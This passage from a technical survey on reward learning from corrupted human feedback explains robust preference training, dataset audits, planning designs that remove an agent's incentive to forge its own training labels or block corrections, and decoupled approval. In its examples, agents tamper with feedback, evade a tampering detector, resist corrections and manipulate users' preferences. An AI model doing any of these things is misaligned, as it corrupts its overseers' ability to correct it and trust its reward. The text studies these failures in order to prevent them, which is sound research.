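A false label might record that the owner prefers the shower to the kitchen. With β = 5 built into the rewards, the shower's reward minus the kitchen's is −4. Ordinary training adjusts the model in proportion to 1 − P, which is 0.98 here. With λ = 0.2, the offset is 5.4, P becomes 0.8 and the adjustment falls to 0.2. No comparison can produce an adjustment larger than λ, so the false label now counts for as much as a correct label on a close comparison, instead of nearly four times as much, though it still pushes the model the wrong way.

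Bukharin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the squared error of the learned reward. It contains the term 4s/n, where s is the number of wrong labels and n is the number of comparisons, so the limit falls to zero only if the share of wrong labels does too. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the term is 0.4 whether there are 1,000 comparisons or 10,000.

On three simulated robots, the method beat ordinary training in nearly every test. With moderate random errors, for example, one robot scored 85 per cent of what an agent trained on the true reward achieved, up from 67 per cent with ordinary training. When the researchers flipped the clearest quarter of comparisons, both methods failed. Ordinary training scored 8 to 21 per cent and the new method 16 to 26 per cent. This looks like the opposite of Wu's result for clear pairs. A likely reason is that Wu tested verdicts on a fixed set of answers,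 whereas a robot in training moves towards whatever behaviour has the highest learned reward, so mistakes about the best and worst behaviour do the most harm.

#### Weights that can reverse a label

The newest successor drops the assumption that errors are rare. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1:

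P(recorded choice) = w × P(true preference agrees) + (1 − w) × P(true preference disagrees).

Training uses a label as given when its weight is 1, ignores it when the weight is ½ and reverses it when the weight is 0. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label. In tests on a language model trained with 10 to 30 per cent of labels flipped, performance did not fall as the share of flipped labels grew, and it exceeded that of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels.

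Luo and colleagues also calculate a limit on how well anyone can detect a flip from a single label. If the true rewards are known and a label is as likely to be flipped as not, a guess about whether it is flipped will be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the reward difference multiplied by β. This minimum is 1.8 per cent for the kitchen and the shower, but 27 per cent for the kitchen and the hall, because an honest owner often picks the hall anyway. Finding every flip among 10,000 comparisons would require |d| to be about log 10,000, or 9.2, in every pair. So with one label per pair, no method can repair the close calls, which do the most damage in Wu's experiment.

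The method also needs a first fit that is closer to the true reward than to its opposite. Reversing every label and the sign of every weight gives an equally good fit, so if most labels are wrong, the method will change the correct labels to wrong ones.

Another approach is to leave out suspect labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for dropping labels that fit poorly with the model's scores for similar answers. This would probably not remove a consistent fault in the shower's ratings, because the faulty ratings all agree with each other.

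Automatic methods also give very different estimates of how much of the data is wrong. Bukharin and colleagues' method flagged 1.2 per cent of the comparisons in HH-RLHF. Pan and colleagues ran a standard error-finding program on the same collection and flagged 39 per cent of the individual answers. Wu puts the collection's existing error rate at 10 to 15 per cent. None of these figures comes from rechecking the labels one by one, and a designer who relied on one of them could be off by a factor of thirty.

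### Learning which raters to trust

If the designer knows who gave each label, the learner can judge people instead of single answers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater k a trust value tₖ and learn it together with the reward:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−tₖ(R(A) − R(B)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a separate β for each rater, except that β can be negative. A rater who answers at random gets a β near zero. A hostile rater who always prefers the worse option gets a negative β, so when he picks the shower over the kitchen, the learner counts it as evidence for the kitchen. The raters don't need to judge the same clips.

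A consistently hostile rater can be more useful than one who answers at random. In one simulated walking task with 500 comparisons and five raters, two of them reliable and two random, the agent scored 533 when the fifth rater was hostile and 263 when the fifth was random.

The weakness is the same one that Armstrong and Mindermann found in demonstrations. Reversing the reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data cannot show which side is hostile. Hosseini and colleagues settle this by starting with all rewards at zero and equal trust in everyone, which turns the first training step into a majority vote. They ran each mix of raters 200 times:

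| Raters | Runs that learned the right reward |
|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% |
| Three reliable, one hostile | 100% |
| One reliable, three hostile | 0% |

With ten raters, the method succeeded about 99 per cent of the time when reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one in four raters was hostile. Agents trained with the method succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, while those trained with a standard method that treats all raters as equally reliable had a success rate near zero. All the labels in these experiments came from simulated raters.

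The method can also fail without a hostile majority. It gives less weight to a rater who lies only some of the time, but doesn't reverse their answers. A single trust value also can't describe someone who is right about every room except the shower. And the method assumes that everyone is judging by the same true reward. If one rater in four has different but legitimate values, the learner may treat her as hostile and do the opposite of what she asks. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

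### Guarantees when corruption is limited

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, ask how much several imperfect raters can help if none is too far off. In each of K rounds, M raters compare the agent's run with a reference run. Each rater's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by at most ω in total. Regret here is the lost chance that an ideal judge would prefer the agent's run to the reference. If the agent knows how its actions affect the world, their algorithm's regret grows roughly as

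√(K/M) + ω.

They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can give much higher regret, up to about ω√K. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons whose outcomes are very uncertain under the current model, because a biased label does the most damage there.

With 10,000 rounds, four raters and ω = 10, the formula gives 50 + 10 = 60, ignoring constants, while pooling could give about 1,000. Using 100 raters lowers the formula's total to 20. Adding more raters after that helps little, because the remaining 10 comes from their errors.

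The guarantee is useful only if the average error per round shrinks over time. If a rater's probabilities are off by 0.05 in every round, the errors total 500 after 10,000 rounds and 5,000 after 100,000, so the average loss per round may never shrink. The raters' random errors must also be independent, and the designer must supply an upper limit on ω. The guarantee no longer holds if the true ω exceeds that limit.

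The algorithm in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, designed for an adversary who can flip a limited number of labels, also limits the weight of comparisons unlike those it has already seen. It sets each weight before the label arrives, so the adversary can't influence the weight. The algorithm aims to do well in the worst runs, for example the worst 20 per cent, instead of on average. Focusing on the worst 20 per cent multiplies the part of the regret limit due to flips by 5, but the part due to ordinary uncertainty by only √5, or about 2.2.

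In a small simulation with 20 flips in 6,000 rounds, regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 with the weights and 5,400 to 5,500 without them. A learner that ignored corruption sometimes had even lower regret. But with 80 flips, its range of plausible rewards excluded the true one in every trial, so its good results were not guaranteed. The theory also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

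### Auditing the data

All these methods depend on something that the labels alone cannot reveal, such as the flip rate, a limit on corruption or whether most raters are reliable. A designer can get evidence about it by rechecking a random sample under trusted conditions:

1. Draw comparisons at random from the whole dataset, including those that look fine.
2. Give them to people who have enough time, a clear view of everything that matters and no connection to the original raters.
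3. Show both options in random order and ask for a fresh choice without revealing the old label. Wu's results suggest that people asked to confirm a recorded choice will often defend it even if it is wrong.
4. Count the disagreements, and have several people judge each disputed case.

If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, the chance that a sample of 30 contains no wrong labels is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Rechecking 30 labels and finding no errors is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below about 10 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 rechecks with no errors. The designer also needs more than 30 labels to estimate the rate. If 30 out of 300 labels are wrong, the true rate is probably between 7 and 13 per cent.

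Honest answers can differ, especially when the options are close. With β = 5, two honest answers comparing the kitchen with the hall would differ 39 per cent of the time, but two comparing the kitchen with the shower would differ only 3.5 per cent of the time. Disagreement on a clear case is therefore much stronger evidence of corruption than disagreement on a close one. In Wu's experiment, people agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56 per cent of the time, which could reflect many close comparisons as well as many mistakes.

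A random sample can also miss errors that are concentrated in one place. Suppose 1 per cent of the comparisons involve the shower and all of those are wrong. Thirty random rechecks would include no shower comparisons 74 per cent of the time. A better check also takes separate samples for each rater, each type of situation and the behaviour that the reward model scores highest, since the agent will seek that behaviour out. One recheck from the shower group would then be enough to find the fault.

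The trusted labels can also help correct the rest. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70 per cent of 100,000 comparisons. In an audited sample of 300, the judge prefers the longer answer 71 per cent of the time and trusted people do so 56 per cent of the time. The judge's bias is about 15 points, so the corrected figure for the whole dataset is about 55 per cent. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of correction to each training step.

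They show that the full correction removes the bias but can add a lot of noise when there are few trusted labels, and that collecting more of the judge's labels can't reduce this noise below a certain level. Their method therefore corrects only part of the bias when the judge is fairly accurate and the trusted sample is small. With scarce human labels, it did better than earlier corrections in training language models of up to 3 billion parameters. The correction still depends on what the trusted sample covers. If none of the 300 trusted comparisons includes a shower, the designer has no direct evidence for correcting the judge's labels on showers.

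## Deciding which reward estimate the agent plans with

Suppose every label the household robot has received so far is correct, and its reward model rates the kitchen at 0.8 and the shower at 0. The robot could still end up in the shower, because it has found the file that stores its training labels and could add a false one, "shower: 1". With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the kitchen has a return of 8. Writing the label gives no reward for one step, but if the updated reward model then gives 1 for every step in the shower, the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot prefers this plan.

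The plan scores highest only because the robot evaluates its future in the shower with the reward model it expects to have by then. The current reward model gives the same plan a return of 0. The designer therefore has to decide which version of the reward model the agent uses to score its plans, however good the data are.

### Direct and indirect incentives

Everitt and Hutter say that an agent has a *direct incentive* to corrupt its data if it prefers a corrupting policy because the false data will raise the reward model's estimates. The robot that writes "shower: 1" has a direct incentive.

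An agent has an *indirect incentive* if it prefers a corrupting policy for any other reason. Suppose a robot runs a powerful vacuum cleaner because its reward model assigns high reward to clean floors, and the motor jams the radio link that carries the owner's complaints. The incentive is indirect because the robot would vacuum just as much if the complaints got through.

We can separate the two formally by comparing two policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities but different training data. If the agent values the policies differently, it has a direct incentive.

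Indirect incentives are dangerous mainly when the corrupt data reinforce themselves. If the link recovers whenever the vacuum cleaner stops, the complaints eventually arrive and correct the reward model. But Everitt and Hutter also describe an action that inserts a maximum reward for repeating that action. An agent that takes it once by accident may repeat it forever, even if it never planned to mislead its reward model.

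### Three ways to score a plan

Everitt and Hutter compare three designs for an agent that simulates possible futures and scores them. Let h be a simulated sequence of actions and observations, and let RP(h | d) be the reward that the reward model assigns to h after training on data d.

- *Stationary*: R(h) = RP(h | past data)
- *Dynamic*: R(h) = RP(h | past data and simulated future data)
- *Counterfactual*: R(h) = Σ P(d̃ | default policy) × RP(h | d̃)

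The counterfactual formula sums over every set of data d̃ that the agent might have received if it had followed a fixed default policy from the start. The agent estimates the probability of each set from what it has learned about the world.

| Design | Reward model that scores the plan | Direct incentive? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | As it stands | No, if the agent ignores later changes to its reward model | Inconsistent plans, no wish to learn |
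| Dynamic | As it will be after future data | Yes, without further safeguards | The safeguards are hard to build |
| Counterfactual | As it would be under the default policy | No | More computation, possibly irrelevant data |

A reward model that works like a lookup table shows the weakness of the dynamic design. For each situation, the table returns the latest entry, or the average of all entries if that situation has none. Every true reward is below 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, so a policy that leaves the table alone has a return of at most 0.5 × 10 = 5. If a policy takes the same actions but also adds an entry at every step that gives the current situation a reward of 1, its return is 10.

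Both policies have the same true return because they do the same things in the world. The stationary design gives them equal scores because it ignores entries added later. The counterfactual design also gives them equal scores, because it uses only entries that the default policy would have produced.

### The cost of planning with today's estimate

An agent with the stationary design may keep changing its plans, because each update to the reward model gives it a new goal. Everitt and Hutter compare it to a man who keeps making dental appointments and cancelling them at the last minute. The agent also has no reason to find out more about the true reward, since better information would not change the scores its current reward model gives.

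This agent also doesn't act on corrections it can foresee. Suppose it knows that people disapprove of stealing, but its reward model has not learned this. The agent will steal until someone notices and sends new data. With the dynamic design, it might never steal, because it would expect the correction.

Another choice is whether the agent foresees that its later actions will follow an updated reward model. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects and judges them by its current goal. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a command that would replace its goal with one that is always fully satisfied. If the agent judges the change by its current goal, it won't use the command, because it would then stop trying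 to win at chess.

That is reassuring if the current goal is right, but in reward learning the goal is unfinished, and the same reasoning gives the agent a motive to block corrections. Everitt and Hutter warn that it could incapacitate the people who supply the data to do this. They therefore recommend the stationary design only for agents that plan as if the current reward model will stay in use. Such an agent doesn't resist corrections, but it also doesn't protect its reward model from accidents or attackers.

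In the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference in a grid world with rocks and diamonds. The agent's initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects it, and other tiles let the agent change the values itself. The best policy depends on the design:

- A standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both.
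- An agent that plans with today's reward function and foresees the correction avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that plans with today's reward function and ignores later changes does not avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes another way to stop an agent from resisting updates. The method gives the agent a new goal of taking the actions that would be good under its original goal if it accepted updates. It works with any reward function, but it can't remove a desire for self-preservation that is part of the original goal.

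### Why a Bayesian agent cannot plan to persuade itself

The dynamic design loses its direct incentive if a single Bayesian reasoner both predicts the world and infers the true reward. Its current belief in a reward function R is already the average of the beliefs it expects to have later:

P(R) = Σ P(d) × P(R | d),

where the sum runs over the data d that it might receive. No plan can shift this average.

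Take again the robot that starts out 90 per cent sure that the shower is wonderful, not worthless. It can ask its owner to compare the shower with the kitchen. With β = 5, as before:

| Her answer | Probability of the answer | Robot's belief in a wonderful shower afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 34% | 71.1% |
| Shower | 66% | 99.7% |

The average of the two later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 90 per cent. If the robot instead forges the answer "shower", it knows that this answer would appear whether or not the shower is wonderful, so the answer carries no information and the belief stays at 90 per cent.

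Forging an answer also lowers the reward the robot can expect. After an honest answer, it can choose the better room and expects a reward of about 0.93 per step. After a forged one, it goes to the shower and expects 0.90. A Bayesian agent therefore generally prefers informative data, which is often, but not always, uncorrupted.

The agent may still prefer a corrupt state. For example, a robot with an ordinary reward signal can't tell a wonderful shower from a broken sensor, so it may move into the shower without falsifying anything. Everitt and colleagues add that the designer, not the agent, must specify how the data depend on the true reward. The Boltzmann model describes an owner pursuing her goals, so it doesn't describe data the agent has forged.

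Full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation, and engineers usually prefer to build the reward model as a separate component. If that component treats every label as correct, a forged answer will change its estimate. Everitt and Hutter suggest a *corruption test*: the agent may follow a policy only if, for every possible reward function, it expects the reward model's future probability to equal, on average, the model's current one. Asking the owner honestly passes the test, but forging the answer "shower" fails because it would raise the reward model's probability for "shower" from 90 to 99.7 per cent every time.

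The test can be too strict. If the robot has overheard the owner complaining about the shower, it can predict that even an honest question will lower the reward model's estimate, so honest questions fail the test too. In some cases no policy passes.

### Planning with the data a default policy would have produced

The counterfactual design needs neither a Bayesian reward model nor a corruption test, and its plans stay consistent over time. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the default policy could be to visit the user and stay there. An agent that knows how the user makes corrections can work out that this visit would have produced a reward function favouring diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

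However, the agent can't improve its reward estimate by asking a useful question that the default policy would not have asked. If the default policy never produces information about the shower, the estimate of the shower's value is only a guess. Everitt and Hutter suggest a default policy that explores at random or seeks knowledge. The agent may also ignore a real correction, because if the owner objects to something that would never have happened under the default policy, her objection may not appear in the data used to estimate the reward.

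### Tracing incentives with diagrams

The 2018 draft proves its results with equations, while the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues uses *causal influence diagrams*. In these diagrams, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its rewards and circles are everything else. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from a decision, through that thing, to a reward.

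For an agent that maximises the reward it observes, one path is

today's action → tomorrow's reward function → tomorrow's reward.

If the agent plans with today's reward function but foresees changes, the path is longer:

today's action → tomorrow's reward function → tomorrow's action → later state → reward under today's function.

The agent can now gain from influencing its future reward function only by steering its own later actions, so it tries to preserve today's reward function. If it ignores later changes to the reward function when planning, it has no reason to influence them, because doing so can't increase the reward it expects.

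In the Bayesian and counterfactual designs, feedback affects reward only through the agent's own later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that it could also lead an agent to interrogate its user by force.

A missing path proves that an incentive is absent, but a path shows only that one is possible, since the effect along it may be zero. The conclusions also depend on which arrows the designer leaves out. For example, the diagrams assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

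### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions on the learning process itself. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the average reward function it expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world fix the probabilities of the reward functions, so the agent's actions can only reveal those facts.

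In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask.

They tested this with simple learning agents in a grid world. Reaching the money earns 10 if the right career is banking, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if it is medicine, and each step costs 0.1. An agent that asks nobody plans with the average of the two reward functions. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have got from a default policy of walking to the mother:

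| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its true return | Counterfactual agent's true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and random | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Random but always the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

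In the first case, the agent takes a detour that lowers its return under both reward functions, because it gets the easier goal only if it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer would give it a less favourable goal. The comparison somewhat favours the counterfactual agent, because the experiment treats the mother's answer as correct and the default policy is to ask her.

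The process in the third case is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, so the average doesn't depend on which parent the agent asks, but the answer itself might. In a more worrying example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and normally its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal so that it earns reward by losing. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it reverses the goal, so this process is also unriggable. But the agent reverses the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

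Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but uninfluenceable processes are hard to build in practice. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so the designer would have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent uses an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that people will replace it. The agent then has no reason to stop people from replacing the process if it goes wrong.

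### When the agent can change the person

These designs assume that the person's true preferences are fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) finds similar trade-offs when an AI system can change those preferences.

Scoring each moment by the person's preferences at that moment resembles the dynamic design. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. The system gains from converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

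The stationary design, which scores everything by his initial preferences, avoids this if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one, even if he would otherwise change his mind. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. The stationary design makes him a poet and keeps him miserable. The counterfactual design uses the preferences he would have had without the system. This doesn't help Derek, because he would have kept his ambition and never acted on it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each one either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

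### What decoupled data add

Decoupled data mainly help with the problems that remain once the direct incentive is gone. With the stationary design, low rewards around corrupting actions can prevent a self-reinforcing loop, but Everitt and Hutter point out that a worse action can always overwrite enough of the earlier data to start the loop.

An agent with a Bayesian reward model can use decoupled data to distinguish a wonderful shower from a broken sensor, under conditions like those of Theorem 19. The counterfactual design depends on decoupled data even more, because the default policy may visit only a few places and the reward model has to learn about the rest from those.

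The owner's feedback can't replace the decision to score simulated futures with the reward model. Feedback may train the reward model to give tampering a low reward, but a robot that simply maximises the reward number it receives can avoid that penalty by overwriting the model's output.

### Tests in trained agents

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested the incentive rather than a remedy by having language models answer questions and grade their own answers. When the grade set the reward, the reward rose close to its maximum while accuracy stayed low. When the models graded themselves but the grade didn't affect the reward, reward and accuracy stayed linked. This fits the diagrams, since the only change was removing the path from the grade to the reward.

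A form of planning with the current estimate now has a practical test, by Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their method filters what the agent learns from:

1. The agent has an experience whose reward differs noticeably from its reward model's prediction.
2. The program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
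3. It scores both resulting policies with the agent's current reward model and its current estimate of long-term value.
4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

The experiments covered four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In a version of the rocks and diamonds world, for example, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. Ordinary agents exploited such faults, while agents with the filter performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Comparing policies after a single training step did not reliably prevent exploitation, so the filter had to look further ahead.

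The method needs clean data to start from. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected it in copies with the exploit removed, which served the same purpose as a safe state. In one grid world, 300 steps of training on such data were enough for every run to avoid the exploit, but without any, the filter gave no protection. Freezing the reward model after this initial training, with no filter, also matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the benefit seems to come from the clean data. The filter mattered where the initial reward model contained errors.

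The filter did not solve the problem of corrupted observations by itself. In one grid world, stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The filter worked there only because the researchers supplied a model of the world that the bucket could not corrupt. They also used the environment's true rules to score policies in every task, except in one experiment with a learned model. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

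Like the stationary design, the filter has difficulty with corrections, because it rejects data that would lead to behaviour that scores worse under the current estimate. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. For example, a robot that started out overrating the shower might discard the feedback that would have sent it back to the kitchen.

No comparable test of the counterfactual design or of a full Bayesian reward learner seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The evidence for both is still limited to proofs and experiments in small grid worlds.

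## Collecting approval for actions the agent did not take

The planning agents in the previous section need a model of the world to score imagined futures. Many agents have no such model. They try an action, receive feedback and become more or less likely to repeat the action, so an action that tampers with the feedback can reinforce itself. To prevent this, Uesato and colleagues ask the person to evaluate a different action from the one the agent carries out.

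The method is called *decoupled approval*. *Approval* is a person's rating of a proposed action and its later consequences. If the owner approves of the robot walking to the kitchen, she has already considered what it will do there. The agent then only has to choose the action with the highest immediate approval, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0.

### One action to take, another to ask about

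At each step:

1. The agent observes the current state s.
2. It draws two actions independently from the same policy π, an action a to carry out and an action k to ask about. They are sometimes the same.
3. It carries out a, which leads to a new state s′.
4. The person rates k as something to do in s. The agent receives this rating in s′, possibly corrupted, as the number d.
5. The agent updates the parameters θ of its policy using only the rating of k:

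new θ = θ + α × d × ∇log π(k | s).

Here α is the step size, and changing the parameters in the direction ∇log π(k | s) makes k more likely. Ordinary learning from approval uses the same formula, but the feedback is always about the action taken, so k = a.

Uesato and colleagues explain decoupled approval by comparing it with a robot that describes each action to its owner and waits for her rating before moving. An action that hasn't happened yet can't corrupt its own rating. But the owner would have to answer before every move, whereas with decoupled approval she can answer later.

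They analyse the method in a *corrupt feedback MDP*, which extends the corrupt reward MDP from reward numbers to any type of feedback. The agent submits a question along with each action, and the corruption can depend on the new state s′, the question and the true answer. Since no agent can learn if corruption can take any form, they assume it adds an offset c(s′), which depends on the new state but not on the question. A button that adds 10 points to every rating fits this assumption.

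### Why the offset drops out

Let δ(s, k) be the person's true rating of k. The agent receives δ(s, k) + c(s′), so its average update is proportional to the average of

(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) × ∇log π(k | s).

The offset has no effect on this average:

1. The expression splits into a part with the true rating and a part with the offset.
2. The offset depends on the action taken, and the agent drew k independently of that action. The average of c(s′) × ∇log π(k | s) is therefore the average offset times the average of ∇log π(k | s).
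3. The average of ∇log π(k | s) is Σ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s), which equals Σ ∇π(k | s). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0.

Only the part with the true rating remains, and the average update is the same as it would be without corruption.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to do useful work, which has an approval of 1, or to tamper, which has an approval of 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives:

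| Action taken | Action asked about | Rating received |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Work | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 |

An ordinary learner is always rated on the action it took, so it compares 1 for work with 10 for tampering and learns to tamper. A decoupled learner encounters all four cases equally often, so its ratings average 6 for work and 5 for tampering, which preserves the true difference of 1.

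The offset still makes learning noisier. If the agent tampers and happens to ask about tampering, it receives a 10, and that single update pushes it the wrong way. In this example, the variance of the updates is about 220 times what it would be without corruption, though it shrinks as the agent learns to tamper less.

Uesato and colleagues ran this example 100 times from random starting points. The decoupled learner favoured work at least 80 per cent of the time in 95 runs, while the ordinary learner did so in none. They also generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions each. Decoupled learners reached 80 per cent of the approver's return in all of these worlds, while ordinary approval learners did so in 35 per cent of them.

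#### A hidden link between action and question

Drawing the two actions independently doesn't always prevent tampering. Uesato and colleagues also tested a version based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's approval. In the example above, this version usually learned to tamper.

This happened because the policy changes during training. While the agent favours tampering, it tampers more and asks about tampering more, so questions about tampering tend to coincide with the extra 10 points without causing them. Making larger updates for questions the agent rarely asks corrects for this. With the correction, 98 of 100 runs clearly favoured work, compared with 15 without it.

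### Feedback the agent can push around

The main experiments used REALab, the simulated 3D world described earlier, which stores feedback as the distance between two blocks. In the *Unlock Door* task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

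Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They used a neural network to supply the approval ratings and did not try to make it penalize tampering.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| From rewards it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |
| From exposed rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
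| From exposed rewards, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| From exposed approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| From exposed approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |

Both approval agents in the table used policy gradients, the type of update given above. Moving the blocks could not increase the reward of the agent with protected rewards, so its 6 per cent is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The agent trained with decoupled approval disturbed them at the same rate.

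Most of the improvement came from approval itself. An agent that learns only from ratings of its next action has no reason to cross the room to reach a block. It collected apples until its route passed close to a block, then picked the block up and carried it to raise its ratings. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering but hardly changed the return. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent and raised the average return from 9.5 to 11.9.

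The results are averages of only two training runs per agent. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 points between runs, except for standard learners, whose rates differed by 20 points across three runs. Returns differed by less than 1 between runs, so the gap between 13.4 and 13.7 means little.

In another task, *Seek-Avoid*, the approval ratings did penalise tampering, and all the approval agents tampered in only 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling is therefore most useful when the person giving approval doesn't recognise tampering.

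#### A detector that stopped working

A designer could instead train a detector and penalise the agent for any tampering found. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour. They lowered the agent's reward when the network indicated possible tampering, and ended the episode when the predicted probability of tampering exceeded 50 per cent.

The detector caught all the tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to evade it by turning back and forth between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered without ending the episode 46 per cent of the time. Testing a detector on existing agents is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work once an agent can gain by fooling it. A designer can still keep a detector out of training and use it to decide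 whether to release the agent.

#### Demonstrations through the same blocks

Agents that imitated a demonstrator did well when their feedback was protected, with a return of 14.0 and tampering in 8 per cent of episodes. When the demonstrations passed through the blocks, one type of imitation agent earned about half as much and another about a quarter as much.

Uesato and colleagues largely blame the way the blocks stored demonstrations. The demonstrator's actions were stored as numbers, and the agent's random movements often shifted the stored number for the rest of an episode. If 3 means "turn left" and 4 means "move forward", adding 1 turns the first instruction into the second, whereas adding 1 to every approval rating leaves their order unchanged.

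The imitation agents did not seem to tamper on purpose. Kumar and colleagues point out that such an agent could in theory jam the block in one position, which would make the demonstrator appear to repeat a single, easily copied action. In their experiment, the agents ignored the blocks.

Here the rating was more robust than the demonstration, though a demonstration would normally seem richer. Decoupling changed which action the approval described, and tampering fell from 18 to 6 per cent. The format of the feedback can't explain that fall, because approval is a single number whether or not it is decoupled.

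### Where decoupled approval can fail

The proof no longer works if the corruption depends on which action is being rated. Suppose work is rated 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to any rating of tampering. If the agent tampers half the time, the ratings it receives for tampering average 5, so it learns to tamper. If it starts out tampering only 5 per cent of the time, they average 0.5 and it learns to work. The ratings for tampering and work are equal on average when it tampers 10 per cent of the time. An ordinary learner would compare 10 with 1 however rarely it tampered. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the guarantee extends to cases where actions that raise their own ratings are rare, but they have not proved it.

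The faulty shower also violates the assumption, because it turns every number into 1 instead of adding a fixed amount. Suppose the robot is equally likely to walk to the kitchen, with an approval of 0.8, or to the shower, with an approval of 0. The answer arrives after the robot has moved, so if it is in the shower, the answer is 1 whichever action is being rated. Ratings of the kitchen then average (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9, and ratings of the shower average (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The gap halves from 0.8 to 0.4, but the kitchen still rates higher. If the robot always went to the shower, every answer would be 1 and it would learn nothing.

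Changes in the person giving the ratings are harder to handle. If a generous mood raises every rating equally, the effect cancels out, as it does in comparisons. But if an assistant has made its user dependent on a game, she gives higher ratings to suggestions that she play it, whatever the assistant is doing when it asks for her rating.

#### Can people give this feedback?

The theory assumes that people can foresee the consequences of an action well enough to rate it correctly. This is harder when the agent doesn't take the action, because nobody sees what happens next. The right rating also depends on how competent the agent is. For example, climbing a ladder to dust a shelf is a bad plan if the robot tends to fall off, even though it would be a good plan for a steadier robot. In the experiments, actions were rated as if the agent would act well afterwards, but ideally the ratings would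 have reflected its current ability.

People may find it easier to judge larger actions, such as "go to the kitchen", than individual motor commands. But a larger action gives the agent more room to tamper within a single step.

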